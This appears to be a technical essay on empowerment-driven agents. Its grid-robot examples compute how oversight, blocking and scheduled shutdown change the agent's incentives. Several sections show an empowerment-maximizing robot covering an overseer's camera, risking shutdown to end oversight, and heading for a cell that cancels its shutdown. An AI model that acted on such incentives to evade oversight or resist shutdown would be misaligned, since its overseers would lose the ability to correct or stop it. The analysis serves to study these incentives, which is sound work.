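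One of the test levels had two rooms joined by a narrow corridor. Guckelsberger and colleagues mapped the companion's own empowerment at every position and found it particularly low along the edges of the rooms, in the corners and in the corridor, where the companion could not move north or south and many sequences of moves ended in the same few places. They concluded from the map that a companion driven only by its own empowerment would go to the middle of its room and avoid the corridor.

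The grid robot's counts follow the same pattern. In five steps it can reach 36 cells from against a long wall, 21 from the corner of a large room and 11 in a long corridor one cell wide. The corridor scores 3.46 bits, hardly more than the closed room's 3.17, even though the corridor leads somewhere, because the count excludes anything beyond the fifth cell in either direction.

The companion's score also included the player's empowerment and how much the companion's own actions could affect what the player would sense. Guckelsberger and colleagues weighted these at 0.5 and 0.3, and the companion's own empowerment at 0.2. With these weights, the companion followed the player through the corridor, because it would have lost its influence on the player by staying behind. The weight on that influence had to be at least 0.3 for this to happen. At least in this one layout, keeping that influence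 could outweigh the drawback of the corridor's narrowness. The researchers described the companion's behaviour but did not measure how often it occurred.

Leu, Ristić-Durrant and colleagues (2013) used empowerment on a physical robot whose job was to follow a human co-worker. A stereo camera tracked the person, a laser scanner detected obstacles, and a separate computer planned the robot's path from its position, the person's position and the geometry of the room. Empowerment modified this path to keep the robot mobile and prevent it from getting stuck. Salge and Polani report that the robot kept away from walls and obstacles and avoided a narrow passage between it and the person, because entering the passage would have constrained its movement.

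The robot had a hard-coded tendency to follow, and its planner scaled the empowerment map by the distance to the person, so both affected its route. The companion's added terms overcame its aversion to a narrow place, but the robot still avoided one even though the person it was supposed to follow was on the other side. A designer who combines empowerment with a task therefore cannot tell from the empowerment score alone whether the agent will enter a confined space when the task requires it, because that depends on the weights and the shape of the space.

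### Agents that change their enclosures

An agent that can alter its surroundings can respond to confinement by changing the space it is in, as well as by leaving. In their block-world study, Salge and colleagues put agents with different bodies into a world three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth filling the lowest five levels. The agents estimated their scores as in the lava experiments. None of them could leave this world, but they could change how much of it was open to them by picking up, placing and destroying blocks.

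An agent that could fly usually dug down through the middle and destroyed the blocks it removed, since earth was only an obstacle to it. It often left the corners standing, because clearing them would have raised its score too little to justify leaving the high-scoring centre. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug up earth and built it into staircases to the upper levels. In a typical run, its estimated score rose until about turn 700 of 1,000, when it had reached the top of its staircase. Each agent ended up with a world that suited its own body better than the other agent's.

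Some agents escaped spreading lava by digging a hole and shutting themselves in with a block overhead. In the run that Salge and colleagues plotted, just after the agent dropped into the hole, around turn 40, its estimated score was very low for every action it could take next. It then dug a network of tunnels and regained much of its lost score, and it ended with more reachable locations than an agent that had stayed on a small island in the lava.

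The underground agent sometimes stood directly below its ceiling, where removing a block would have let the lava in. That action scored zero, and the agent left the ceiling intact.

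## The agent under oversight

An overseer is a person or system that observes the agent and may block, correct or stop it. Unlike a wall, which stays in place whatever the agent does, an overseer can respond to some actions and ignore others. An overseer affects empowerment only through these responses, which enter the formula through the forward model, p(s|a,r). Oversight can therefore lower an agent's empowerment score, leave it unchanged or even raise it, depending on what the overseer does and how well the agent can predict it.

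### Watching, blocking and stopping

Suppose the grid robot is back on the open floor, where five steps can take it to any of 61 cells and it scores 5.93 bits. An overseer forbids 30 of those cells: the 25 in the columns east of the robot and the five straight north of it. The other 31, including the robot's current cell, are permitted. The overseer checks the robot's position once, after the fifth step. The robot's figures are again hand calculations.

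If the overseer only watches, the score stays at 5.93 bits. Every sequence of moves still ends where it would have without the overseer, and the robot still senses where that is. The score does not depend on what anyone else knows about the robot's actions, so an empowerment maximizer has no preference for privacy as such.

Monitoring is no longer neutral if the overseer acts on what it saw. Capdepuy (2010) points out in the doctoral thesis *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* that when an agent has a memory, its surroundings also have a memory from the point of view of any other agent there. An overseer who records a trespass on Monday and cuts the power on Friday gives the robot's surroundings this kind of memory. The recording changes the robot's score only if the consequence arrives before the scored reading and the forward model predicts it.

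Blocking reduces the number of outcomes the robot can reach. If the overseer refuses every move into a forbidden cell, the robot can end in 31 cells and scores log₂ 31 = 4.95 bits, the same as if a wall ran along the border.

Stopping works differently. Suppose the overseer permanently cuts the robot's power on finding it in a forbidden cell. All 30 forbidden endings then produce the same reading, "off". They merge into one outcome, but the robot can still bring that outcome about and tell it apart from the 31 permitted ones, so it counts as an option. The score is log₂(31 + 1) = 5.00 bits. (Checking after every step would give the same figure, because the robot can reach each permitted cell by a permitted route.)

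| What the overseer does about a forbidden cell | Distinguishable outcomes | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Records the trespass and does nothing | 61 | 5.93 |
| Refuses the move | 31 | 4.95 |
| Cuts the power; the reading is "off" | 32 | 5.00 |
| Cuts the power; the reading is "off" and the place | 61 | 5.93 |
| Cuts the power; the reading is the same as in the starting cell | 31 | 4.95 |

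The robot scores 0.05 bits more when the overseer punishes trespassing with permanent shutdown than when the overseer refuses the move. The robot's own off button raised its score for the same reason. In the fourth row, the threat of shutdown doesn't lower the score, because the robot's final reading is still different for each of the 61 endings.

### An overseer who sometimes misses

Real overseers do not notice everything, so let d be the probability that the overseer detects a robot that has ended in a forbidden cell. The score is 5.00 bits at d = 1 and 5.93 bits at d = 0. For values in between, we can divide the robot's action sequences into two groups by where they end.

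The permitted group has 31 outcomes and no noise, so its capacity is C₁ = log₂ 31. In the forbidden group, the robot reads its true position with probability 1 − d and "off" with probability d, whichever of the 30 cells it chose. This is an erasure channel, like the risk of random shutdown considered earlier, and its capacity is C₂ = (1 − d) log₂ 30.

The two groups never produce the same reading, so the reading always reveals which group the robot's sequence came from. If the robot picks from the forbidden group with probability w, it transmits the choice of group, worth h(w) bits, plus whatever it transmits within the group:

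I = h(w) + (1 − w) C₁ + w C₂

The slope of h(w) is log₂[(1 − w)/w]. At the maximum, the slope of the whole expression is zero, so log₂[(1 − w)/w] = C₁ − C₂, and

w = 2^C₂ / (2^C₁ + 2^C₂)

Write L for log₂(2^C₁ + 2^C₂). Then log₂ w = C₂ − L and log₂(1 − w) = C₁ − L. Putting these into the definition of entropy gives

h(w) = L − (1 − w) C₁ − w C₂

The last two terms cancel those in the expression for I, which leaves I = L, the rule that gave the score of the quiet room with an open door. Claude Shannon stated it for any number of groups in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the paper that founded information theory. In the robot's case 2^C₁ is 31 and 2^C₂ is 30^(1−d), so

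E = log₂(31 + 30^(1−d))

When the overseer detects half of all trespasses, the 30 forbidden cells together count as √30 ≈ 5.5 outcomes, and the score is log₂ 36.5 ≈ 5.19 bits.

| Detection probability d | Forbidden cells count as | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 5.93 |
| 0.1 | 21.4 | 5.71 |
| 0.25 | 12.8 | 5.45 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.19 |
| 0.75 | 2.3 | 5.06 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 5.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 5.00 |

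The robot loses 0.93 bits of empowerment under a perfect overseer, and 0.74 bits under one who catches only half of all trespasses. Reducing a perfect overseer's detection rate to 90 per cent would gain the robot only 0.02 bits. The robot therefore gains very little from interfering with a reliable overseer unless it makes the overseer much less reliable.

### Compliance and the price of the overseer's absence

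The robot's empowerment is 0.93 bits lower when the overseer is sure to stop it if it enters a forbidden cell, and it falls to zero once the robot is stopped. A greedy robot at the border therefore never steps into a forbidden cell where stopping is certain.

The robot would also comply with a less vigilant overseer. If the overseer stops it with probability d as soon as it crosses, the expected score of crossing is at most (1 − d) × 5.93 bits on an open floor. This is less than the score for staying at the border for every d above zero. At d = 0.1, for example, crossing gives at most 5.34 bits and staying gives 5.71. The robot would cross only if it expected something better than open floor on the other side.

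The robot would move away from the border. One cell further west, only 20 of its 61 possible endings are forbidden, and it scores log₂ 42 = 5.39 bits when stopping is certain. The score rises to 5.64, 5.81 and 5.91 bits over the next three cells and reaches 5.93 at the fifth, where no forbidden cell is within range. A greedy robot would walk there without being told to keep its distance, and from then on the overseer would not lower its score.

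The 0.93 bits matter when the robot has nowhere to retreat to, for instance because every place within reach has a similar mix of permitted and forbidden cells. Any action that ended the oversight would then raise its score from 5.00 to 5.93 bits. Covering the camera would raise the score as much as walking out of its range, because the score does not depend on how the oversight ended.

The robot would even risk permanent shutdown to end the oversight. If the attempt had a probability p of causing shutdown, the robot's expected score would be (1 − p) × 5.93, which exceeds 5.00 as long as p is below 15.7 per cent. If the overseer detects only half of all trespasses, the robot has less to gain and the limit falls to 12.5 per cent. Both limits are well below the 46 per cent risk it would take to leave the closed room of nine cells, but they are still large given that the overseer has not yet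 done anything to the robot.

Capdepuy describes a problem with the same structure. Two agents stand outside a bathroom that holds one of them at a time. Each can stay where it is or enter or leave the bathroom, but an agent outside an occupied bathroom can only wait. When the bathroom is empty, both agents have 1 bit of empowerment. When one is inside, it has 1 bit and the other has none. Capdepuy argues that a selfish empowerment maximizer should prefer being inside to standing outside an empty bathroom, although it has 1 bit in both places, because the other agent can't take that bit away while it is inside.

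The two situations have the same one-step score, so this preference appears only when the agent averages over what the other agent might do next. If the other agent is equally likely to enter or stay outside, waiting in front of an empty bathroom has an expected score of 0.5 bits. Another party's ability to block the agent therefore lowers its expected score even before that party acts, and the agent can gain by securing a position where that party cannot block it.

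### Responses that add options

An overseer can also give the agent more outcomes to choose from, as does someone who reacts to the confined robot through a window. Suppose the overseer still cuts the power in forbidden cells, but when the robot is found in a permitted cell, the overseer holds up a card naming its last action: north, south, east, west or wait. The robot's sensor now registers the card as well as the robot's position.

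After four steps, the robot can be in any of 41 cells. From each cell, each of the five possible last actions leads to a different pair of final cell and card, which makes 205 pairs. Five of these end in the starting cell, and the other 200 divide equally between permitted and forbidden cells because the two areas mirror each other through the starting cell. The robot can therefore produce 106 outcomes, which are the 105 permitted pairs plus "off", giving 6.73 bits. This is 0.80 bits more than it would have on the open floor with no overseer, so it would have no reason to end this form of oversight, even though half of the floor remains forbidden.

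A randomly chosen card would add nothing, and neither would a card that named the robot's current cell, because the robot already senses its position.

Salge and Polani make a similar point about people in general. A robot would be drawn to a person who could repair or recharge it, if the robot's forward model extended far enough ahead to include the benefit. They expect an agent that pursues only its own empowerment to drift away from people over time if they offer no such benefit.

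A second problem of Capdepuy's involves an agent that can climb into a well but cannot climb out without another agent's help. While it is in the well, its one-step empowerment is zero, and only the other agent can change that. A robot that an overseer can restart after a shutdown is in much the same position. The overseer's presence has value for the robot only if the robot's model predicts that the overseer will restart it. In Capdepuy's version, there is little reason to predict a rescue, because the agent outside has 1 bit of empowerment whether or not the well is occupied, and so gains nothing by helping.

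### A robot that shuts down near people

Salge and Polani used a simulation to study stopping a robot, as part of their search for general rules of robot behaviour. The usual safety measure is a kill switch that halts all of a robot's motors. They considered this too crude because a robot may be performing a vital function when it is halted, or may need to move to prevent harm.

Salge and Polani simulated a robot and a person on a flat floor with some obstacles, simplifying the set-up of Leu and colleagues, in which a physical robot followed a human co-worker. A safety mechanism made the robot unable to act whenever it was within a fixed distance of the person, so the person could stop the robot by walking up to it. Salge and Polani represented the person's possible behaviour with 2,000 random trajectories, each covering the next three steps, and mapped how the robot's empowerment depended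 on its position.

The score was zero inside the shutdown distance and much lower in the area around it, where the robot still worked but the person might stop it by coming closer. The robot's sensor reported only its position, so a shutdown produced no "off" reading and did not add the extra outcome that raised the grid robot's count from 31 to 32.

Salge and Polani then repeated the calculation with a second model of how the person would move, keeping the person's position, the obstacles and the safety mechanism the same. The second model predicted the person's movement more accurately and assumed that they were heading towards the upper left of the map. The zone of zero empowerment shifted accordingly, and the contrast between high-scoring and low-scoring areas became sharper. They attribute the sharper contrast to the person adding less noise to the robot's predictions. They conclude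 that a robot could keep more of its empowerment near a predictable person if it stayed on the side that the person was moving away from.

Salge and Polani present these maps of a single layout as a proof of principle, and they did not measure how a robot would behave in that layout. The two models differed in direction as well as accuracy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of accuracy. The maps do show that the agent's beliefs about a person can change how it ranks places even when the person's actual power to stop it stays the same.

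A robot that followed the scores on either map would keep away from the person. This suits a mechanism meant to prevent collisions, but it is a drawback if the person has to be nearby to supervise the robot.

### Why unpredictable oversight costs more

The effect of predictability is easier to isolate with the grid robot. Suppose the overseer still forbids 30 of the 61 cells and always cuts the power, but draws the 30 cells at random each time and keeps the draw secret. The overseer is no stricter than before, but the robot now has a 30/61 (49 per cent) chance of being shut down wherever it ends up. By the erasure formula, its score is (31/61) × 5.93 = 3.01 bits, compared with 5.00 when it knows which cells are forbidden. Secrecy lowers the score by about two bits, on top of the 0.93 bits lost to the rule itself.

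If the overseer announced the draw before the robot moved, the score would return to 5.00 bits, and changing the forbidden cells every time would not lower it further.

When the rule is secret, the robot cannot steer towards safe cells, so it loses the use of endings that would have been permitted. Its readings also become partly random. If it chooses evenly among all 61 endings, its final reading has 4.01 bits of uncertainty, but 1.00 bit of that comes from the overseer's draw and does not count towards its score.

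An overseer who forbids nothing can still remove all of an agent's empowerment by being unpredictable. Capdepuy analyses a channel in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the result is 0 if their choices match and 1 if they differ. If the second agent chooses at random and the first does not know its choice, the first agent cannot influence the probability of either result, so it has no empowerment. If it does know, it can produce either result and has 1 bit of empowerment. The second agent is like an overseer with a hidden switch that reverses the controls of a lamp. The lamp can still be on or off, but the agent cannot reliably choose which.

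Capdepuy treats the other party's action as part of the state of the channel, so knowing that action can raise an agent's empowerment. The agent's empowerment is the same whether an overseer acts at random or follows a strict rule that the agent has not yet learned.

Salge and colleagues' study of noise gives some experimental support for this. In one simulation, one of two disc-shaped agents steered by the greedy rule, choosing at each step among five directions according to its four-step empowerment. It started from a range of positions, and most of its paths ended in a collision when the other agent moved straight ahead. Only three did when the other agent steered at random. Collisions did no damage, and nobody could shut the agent down, so it avoided the random agent because that agent was unpredictable, not because it was a threat. An overseer who is hard to predict and can also stop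 the agent would give it both reasons to stay away.

### A companion that mistrusted the player

Guckelsberger and colleagues built a computer-controlled companion for a dungeon game, and it had a similar problem with the player it was supposed to support. The player's shots could kill the companion. To choose a move, the companion averaged its future empowerment over everything the player might do next, giving each action equal weight. It therefore treated the player as equally likely to shoot it or take a step.

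Guckelsberger and colleagues mapped the companion's empowerment at different positions and found low values between the companion and the player. They noted that the companion might "flee" to stay out of the player's shooting range. Salge and Polani, who summarized the study a year later, made the stronger claim that the companion always avoided standing in the player's direction.

The player had six possible actions: four moves, shooting and waiting. If the grid robot faced an overseer with six equally likely actions, one of them a visible and permanent shutdown, its score would fall to 5/6 × 5.93 = 4.94 bits. That is slightly less than the 5.00 bits it has under an overseer who is certain to stop it in nearly half of the cells. A fairly small chance of arbitrary shutdown can therefore lower the score more than a strict rule does.

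To correct the companion's behaviour, Guckelsberger and colleagues added what they called trust. The companion left one of the player's actions out of its average if three conditions held:

- the companion's empowerment was above zero before the action;
- the action would reduce it to zero;
- the probability of this was above a set threshold.

Comparing empowerment before and after the player's move kept the companion from attributing deaths caused by enemies to the player. The companion still considered actions that were unlikely to be fatal, since these might benefit the player. This change raised the expected score of staying within the player's shooting range and made the companion less likely to run away.

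The correction applied only when a single action could reduce the companion's empowerment to zero, that is, when the companion was close to death. Injuries remained in the average, and they mattered because another modification made a wounded figure's actions fail more often. The companion also applied trust only when averaging over future states, and still allowed for a hostile player when computing the empowerment of each state. Guckelsberger and colleagues proposed extending trust to that calculation, weighting the player's actions by how much they would help or harm, and learning what players really do. They present maps and recorded examples of play as evidence, but do not count how often the companion fled before and after the change.

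Trust changes the agent's prediction of what the other party will do, not the empowerment formula. This creates a problem when the other party is an overseer. A player normally has no reason to shoot a companion, so leaving the shot out makes the prediction more accurate. An overseer may well have reason to stop an agent. If the grid robot left every shutdown by the overseer out of its forward model, it would treat forbidden cells like any others and score 5.93 bits at the border. It would then have no reason to avoid the overseer, but also no reason to stay on the permitted side.

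A more accurate model avoids this. If the robot predicts that the overseer will stop it only in forbidden cells, it has no reason to avoid the overseer where those cells are out of reach, and it still has strong reason not to trespass.

Salge and colleagues suggest adding a danger to the agent's model, whereas trust removes one. A designer who wanted an agent to avoid all collisions could make its model predict that any collision would break it, even if this were false. Both methods change the agent's behaviour without modifying the score, but only for as long as the agent keeps the altered model.

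### Scoring the overseer's influence

A designer could also change the score so that it rises when someone can control the agent. Salge and Polani propose human-to-robot transfer empowerment, the channel capacity from a person's actions to the robot's later sensor readings. It measures how much the person can affect what the robot senses.

In the shutdown simulation, this score was slightly higher in a ring around the person at the shutdown distance. A robot standing there would stop or keep moving depending on where the person walked. The robot's own empowerment began to drop in the same area. Salge and Polani explain that control over a shared variable, here the robot's position, is a limited resource, so if one party has full control, the other has none.

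An overseer who can either leave the grid robot on or visibly switch it off has 1 bit of transfer empowerment. Disabling the switch would reduce this to zero. If the designer added the overseer's transfer empowerment to the robot's own score with a weight above 0.93, the robot would lose more than it gained by disabling the switch to escape a certain shutdown.

Transfer empowerment, though, rewards the person's influence over the robot, whether or not the robot obeys. In another of Salge and Polani's simulations, the robot copied the person's movements whenever it could see them, and the score was high wherever it had a clear view. They note that the robot's response need not match the person's action in any particular way, as long as it is consistent. A robot that reliably moved in the opposite direction would score just as well.

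## How far ahead the agent looks

Most of the grid robot's scores so far are for a horizon of five steps, a number the designer chooses. A different choice can change which losses matter to the agent. Klyubin and colleagues call the horizon the measure's "foresight" because anything the agent's actions cannot reach within that many steps has no effect on the score. The score jumps when the horizon becomes long enough for the agent to reach something that gives it extra options, such as the movable box.

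### Shutdown, a closed room and a pause

The table shows how many bits the robot loses, compared with the open floor, when it is permanently off, when it stands at the centre of the closed nine-cell room, and when its motors stop for the next three steps and then work again. The figures are again hand calculations.

| Horizon n | Score on the open floor | Lost to permanent shutdown | Lost to the closed room | Lost to a three-step pause |
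|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 0 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 0.53 | 3.70 |
| 3 | 4.64 | 4.64 | 1.47 | 4.64 |
| 5 | 5.93 | 5.93 | 2.76 | 2.23 |
| 10 | 7.79 | 7.79 | 4.62 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 9.72 | 9.72 | 6.55 | 0.46 |

Permanent shutdown reduces the robot's score to zero at every horizon. The room doesn't lower the score at a one-step horizon, but it lowers it more as the horizon grows, because the robot inside never has more than nine outcomes while the number outside keeps growing. The pause matters less at longer horizons. With a horizon of n steps, a robot that loses its first three moves has n − 3 left, so at ten steps it can reach 113 cells instead of 221.

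When Salge and colleagues compared maps of a maze at different horizons, they noticed that at one step, an agent locked in a room with walls one step away "would have the same empowerment as an agent on an open field". This holds for the grid robot only at the centre of its room. In a corner it can reach three cells instead of five and scores 1.58 bits, so a robot that looks one step ahead would move to the centre and stay there. It would stay even if someone opened a door in the wall, because the centre, the cell beside the door and the cell outside all score 2.32 bits. At two steps these cells score 3.32, 3.46 and 3.70 bits, so a robot that looks two steps ahead would leave the room.

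Changing the horizon can also reverse the robot's choice between two losses. Suppose it had to accept either the closed room or the three-step pause. At a horizon of four steps it would choose the room, which scores 3.17 bits compared with 2.32 for the pause. At five steps the pause scores 3.70 bits, and the robot would choose the pause.

With a horizon of three steps or fewer, the robot gives a pause the same score as permanent shutdown and would take the same risks to avoid it. To escape the pause, a robot with a three-step horizon would accept any chance of permanent shutdown short of certainty. With a ten-step horizon it would accept at most a 12.4 per cent chance, and with a twenty-step horizon at most 4.7 per cent. A designer who wants an agent to tolerate short interruptions therefore has a reason to give it a horizon much longer than the interruptions.

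A short horizon can give even a normally working agent a score of zero. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) describes an environment in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 twice. After the first choice, it always senses 0. After the second, it senses 0 if the two choices matched and 1 if they differed. At the start, its one-step empowerment is zero, as if it were off, but its two-step empowerment is 1 bit.

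*Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies* (Anthony, 2017), a doctoral thesis that includes joint work with Polani and Nehaniv, treats the choice of horizon, n, as one of the main problems with empowerment. Anthony suggests that an agent in an unknown world start with the smallest horizon and lengthen it only if the agent can't observe any freedom to act. This would be a poor rule for detecting confinement. The robot at the centre of the closed room already has five options at one step, so it would never lengthen its horizon far enough for the walls to lower its score.

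### A shutdown scheduled for step 8

Some shutdowns happen at a known time. Suppose the robot is on the open floor and its power will go off permanently at step 8, leaving it seven more moves. Nothing it does can change this, and its forward model correctly predicts the shutdown. From step 8 on, its sensor returns a blank.

With a horizon of five steps, the robot scores 5.93 bits, the same as a robot with no shutdown ahead, because the shutdown comes after the horizon ends. With a horizon of ten steps, it scores zero, although it is still running and free to move, because the tenth reading will be blank whatever it does. The formula uses only the final reading, so the seven moves the robot can make before the shutdown do not count.

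The result depends on the sensor. Suppose a ceiling camera tracks the robot, and the camera's readings still count as the robot's own after the power cut. The tenth reading then shows where the robot stopped. The robot can choose among 113 stopping places, so its empowerment is 6.82 bits.

| Horizon n | No shutdown | Shutdown at step 8, sensor blank | Shutdown at step 8, position still sensed | Three-step pause starting now |
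|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.93 | 5.93 | 5.93 | 3.70 |
| 7 | 6.82 | 6.82 | 6.82 | 5.36 |
| 8 | 7.18 | 0 | 6.82 | 5.93 |
| 10 | 7.79 | 0 | 6.82 | 6.82 |
| 20 | 9.72 | 0 | 6.82 | 9.26 |

With a ten-step horizon, a permanent shutdown in which the robot's position is still sensed has the same score as a three-step pause. The pause removes moves 1 to 3 and the shutdown removes moves 8 to 10, so either way the robot has seven moves in which to choose its final position. With a longer horizon, the two scores would differ.

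When the sensor goes blank, every action leads to a state that scores zero with a ten-step horizon, including pressing the robot's own off button. The robot then has no reason to prefer seven more steps of activity to none, so it chooses by its tie-breaking rule. With the camera, switching off at once still scores zero, but every other action scores 6.41 bits, so the robot would not press the button.

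A robot with a five-step horizon behaves normally for two moves. When it chooses its third, it compares states whose fifth reading comes at step 8, and all the scores drop from 5.93 bits to zero at once. With the camera, the scores would fall gradually as the robot used up its moves, to 5.36 bits with four moves left and 2.32 bits with one.

Temporary shutdowns can cause the same problem if they are scheduled ahead. Suppose the power goes off at step 8 and returns at step 11, and the sensor is blank in between. When the five-step robot chooses its third, fourth and fifth moves, the readings it uses to score its options all fall inside that gap. Every option scores zero, so the robot has no reason to avoid switching itself off for good, even though it would otherwise be running again at step 11.

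Anthony describes a related weakness. Two states have the same three-step empowerment if the agent can reach equally many states from each, even if all the states reachable from one of them are dead ends. The five-step robot with a scheduled shutdown has this problem, because its score counts the 61 places it can reach but ignores how little it can do after reaching them. Anthony's remedy is to include the empowerment of the later states in the score.

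The horizon matters more when the robot can prevent the shutdown. Suppose entering a certain cell before step 8 cancels the shutdown, and the cell is six moves away. With a ten-step horizon, a step towards the cell leads to a state that scores 5.95 bits, because from there the robot can either cancel the shutdown with five moves left in its horizon or let it happen. Waiting leads to a state that scores 5.39 bits, and a step in any other direction leads to one that scores zero. The robot therefore goes straight to the cell and arrives with one move to spare.

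A robot that looks five steps ahead, and whose designer broke ties in favour of waiting, would stand still for two moves. By the time the shutdown affected its scores, it would have only five moves left and would need six to reach the cell. If the cell were five moves away, the robot would set off on its third move and arrive just in time. The shorter horizon delays the robot's resistance to shutdown without removing it, and whether the robot can still reach the cell in time depends on the distance.

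### Long horizons in small worlds

Computation limits how far ahead an agent can look. The robot has about 95 trillion possible action sequences of 20 steps. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv reduced the work by keeping only the few sequences that contributed most to the score and extending those from their endpoints. But even with unlimited computing power, a very long horizon can leave an agent with no reason to prefer one option over another.

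Salge and colleagues point out that in a maze of 100 cells, an agent with a horizon of 100 steps can get from any cell to any other, so every cell scores log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because agents that know and can do everything see no structure in the world and have to act through beings with limited knowledge and power, as the gods did in the Trojan War. In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) mapped empowerment in a small grid world at horizons of 1, 3, 5 and 32 steps and found the last map mostly uniform. They therefore use a weighted combination of several horizons.

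Anthony reports a test on a much larger world, a computer-generated network of 400,000 nodes in which each new node linked to three existing ones, favouring those that already had many links. He compared empowerment at horizons of two to seven steps with each node's closeness centrality, a standard measure of how near it is to all the others. At two steps, empowerment picked out the most central nodes but hardly distinguished the rest. By seven steps, an agent could reach nearly the whole network from almost anywhere, and the central nodes all scored about the same. Anthony calls the failure at short horizons "blindness" and the failure at long ones "boredom". The horizon that is too long depends on how closely connected the world is, as well as on its size. Seven steps were enough here, whereas crossing an empty floor of only 100 cells from corner to corner takes 18.

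A closed room still scores lower than the floor around it at any horizon. If the nine-cell room has no door and occupies part of a floor of 100 cells, a robot outside can eventually reach 91 cells and scores 6.51 bits wherever it starts, while a robot inside can reach only nine and scores 3.17. The loss from confinement therefore levels off at 3.34 bits, whereas on the unbounded floor it grows without limit as the horizon lengthens.

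For a robot with a very long horizon, opening the door raises the score inside the room by 3.47 bits to 6.64, the same as everywhere else. The robot would still have no reason to go through the door, since it could always leave later. If its forward model predicted that someone might close the door, it would have a reason to leave now.

In a small world, a three-step pause doesn't reduce the robot's empowerment if the horizon is long enough for it to reach every cell after the pause. Permanent shutdown still removes all of its empowerment. With a long horizon, the robot therefore has no incentive to avoid interruptions and detours, but it still has an incentive to avoid permanent shutdown and sealed rooms.

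### Scoring the path as well as the end

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove that in many environments, keeping options open and avoiding shutdown is optimal for most possible reward functions. They considered empowerment as a measure of an agent's power but rejected it for three reasons, which they give in an appendix.

Their first objection is that someone has to choose the horizon arbitrarily, and that this choice ignores the agent's discount rate, which is how much less it values later rewards than earlier ones. The objection carries less weight against an agent that only maximizes empowerment, because such an agent has no rewards and so no discount rate to ignore. A designer who gave it a discount rate would have to choose that number too.

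They also object that the score can go up and down forever as n grows. The grid robot's score never does this in an unchanging world, because the robot can use up spare steps by waiting. But suppose it had to move at every step and was in a plus-shaped chamber with one cell at the centre and one in each of four arms. Starting from the centre, it would be in an arm of its choice after any odd number of steps and back at the centre after any even number. Its score would be 2 bits for every odd horizon and zero for every even one, the same zero it would score if it were switched off.

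The third objection is that the score ignores control over what happens along the way. Two machines might each show black or white after the first action and red or blue after the second. On one, the first action fixes both colours, while on the other the agent chooses each colour separately. Both give the agent 1 bit at one step and 1 bit at two steps, but only the second machine lets it pick any of the four combinations. Turner and colleagues add rewards to an example with the same structure, in which an agent that wants a particular intermediate state and a particular final state can be sure of getting both only if it can choose them independently.

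The scheduled shutdown has the same fault as these last two examples. The robot controls seven readings and the formula ignores all of them.

As a possible repair, Turner and colleagues suggest the channel capacity from the agent's actions to whole trajectories of states, produced by stationary policies. A stationary policy always takes the same action in the same state. Belikov defines a similar score without that restriction and calls it trajectory empowerment:

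max over p(a₁,…,aₙ) of I(A₁,…,Aₙ ; S₁,…,Sₙ | r)

This score is never lower than the usual one, because extra readings can only help in working out what the agent did. It also never falls as n grows, so it would not oscillate in the plus-shaped chamber.

On the open floor, the robot's position after each step shows which of the five actions it just took. Every sequence therefore produces its own path, and the score is n log₂ 5. Stationary policies produce fewer paths because a robot that returns to a cell must repeat the action it took there before. If the state is the robot's position alone, 102,293 different ten-step paths remain on the open floor and 153 in the closed room. The table compares the scores at a horizon of ten steps.

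| Condition of the robot | Final reading only (bits) | Whole path, any action sequence (bits) | Whole path, stationary policies (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 7.79 | 23.22 | 16.64 |
| Closed room, from the centre | 3.17 | 19.91 | 7.26 |
| Three-step pause starting now | 6.82 | 16.25 | 12.25 |
| Shutdown at step 8, sensor blank | 0 | 16.25 | 12.25 |
| Permanent shutdown now | 0 | 0 | 0 |

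Under either version of the repair, a robot that will be off at step 8 no longer scores the same as one that is already off, and it has a reason not to shut down early. The blank sensor also lowers the score less, because the first seven readings have already recorded what the robot did.

Even with the repair, the result depends on the horizon. With a five-step horizon, the agent still cannot detect a shutdown due at step 8, because the shutdown doesn't affect any of the five readings. The robot that was six moves away from being able to cancel the shutdown would still start too late.

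When each path counts as a separate outcome, the closed room lowers the score at ten steps by only 14 per cent, compared with 59 per cent when only the final reading counts. This is because a robot moving around the room's nine cells can follow nearly a million different paths. If it could also feel which wall it had bumped into, its readings would distinguish every action sequence, and the room would not lower the score at all. Salge and colleagues warned that an agent that senses every action it has taken has the same score everywhere, equal to the logarithm of the number of action sequences. Belikov gives a similar example, in which an agent with a notebook gets the maximum score by writing random symbols in it.

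Stationary policies restore most of the loss in score from confinement, because the confined robot soon runs out of new cells. But the score then depends on what counts as part of the state. A robot that can see a countdown to the shutdown is in a different state at every step, so it can act differently each time it returns to a cell. This raises its score from 12.25 to 16.25 bits, close to the 16.64 bits of a robot with no shutdown ahead and no clock.

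Scoring readings along the way predates this critique. In 2008 Klyubin and colleagues mentioned, but did not pursue, "interleaved" variants that use several sensor readings, some taken before the last action. Salge and colleagues later remarked that such a score partly measures the richness of the action sequences themselves, as the closed-room figures confirm.

Capdepuy worked out a version that adds up the information gained at each successive observation. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) sets it beside the original formula. With O for the observations, the sum is

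I(A₁ ; O₁) + I(A₁,A₂ ; O₂ | O₁) + … + I(A₁,…,Aₙ ; Oₙ | O₁,…,Oₙ₋₁)

For the robot with a shutdown at step 8, each of the first seven terms can be as high as 2.32 bits and the last three are zero, so the maximum total is again 16.25 bits.

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, extend this sum to any stretch of actions and any stretch of observations. A designer could then score only the observations before a scheduled shutdown, but would also have to decide where each stretch begins and ends. Abel and colleagues state that their definition gives the original score when the agent fixes its actions in advance and both stretches run from step 1 to step n, but over five steps the grid robot scores 11.61 bits by the sum and 5.93 by the original formula.

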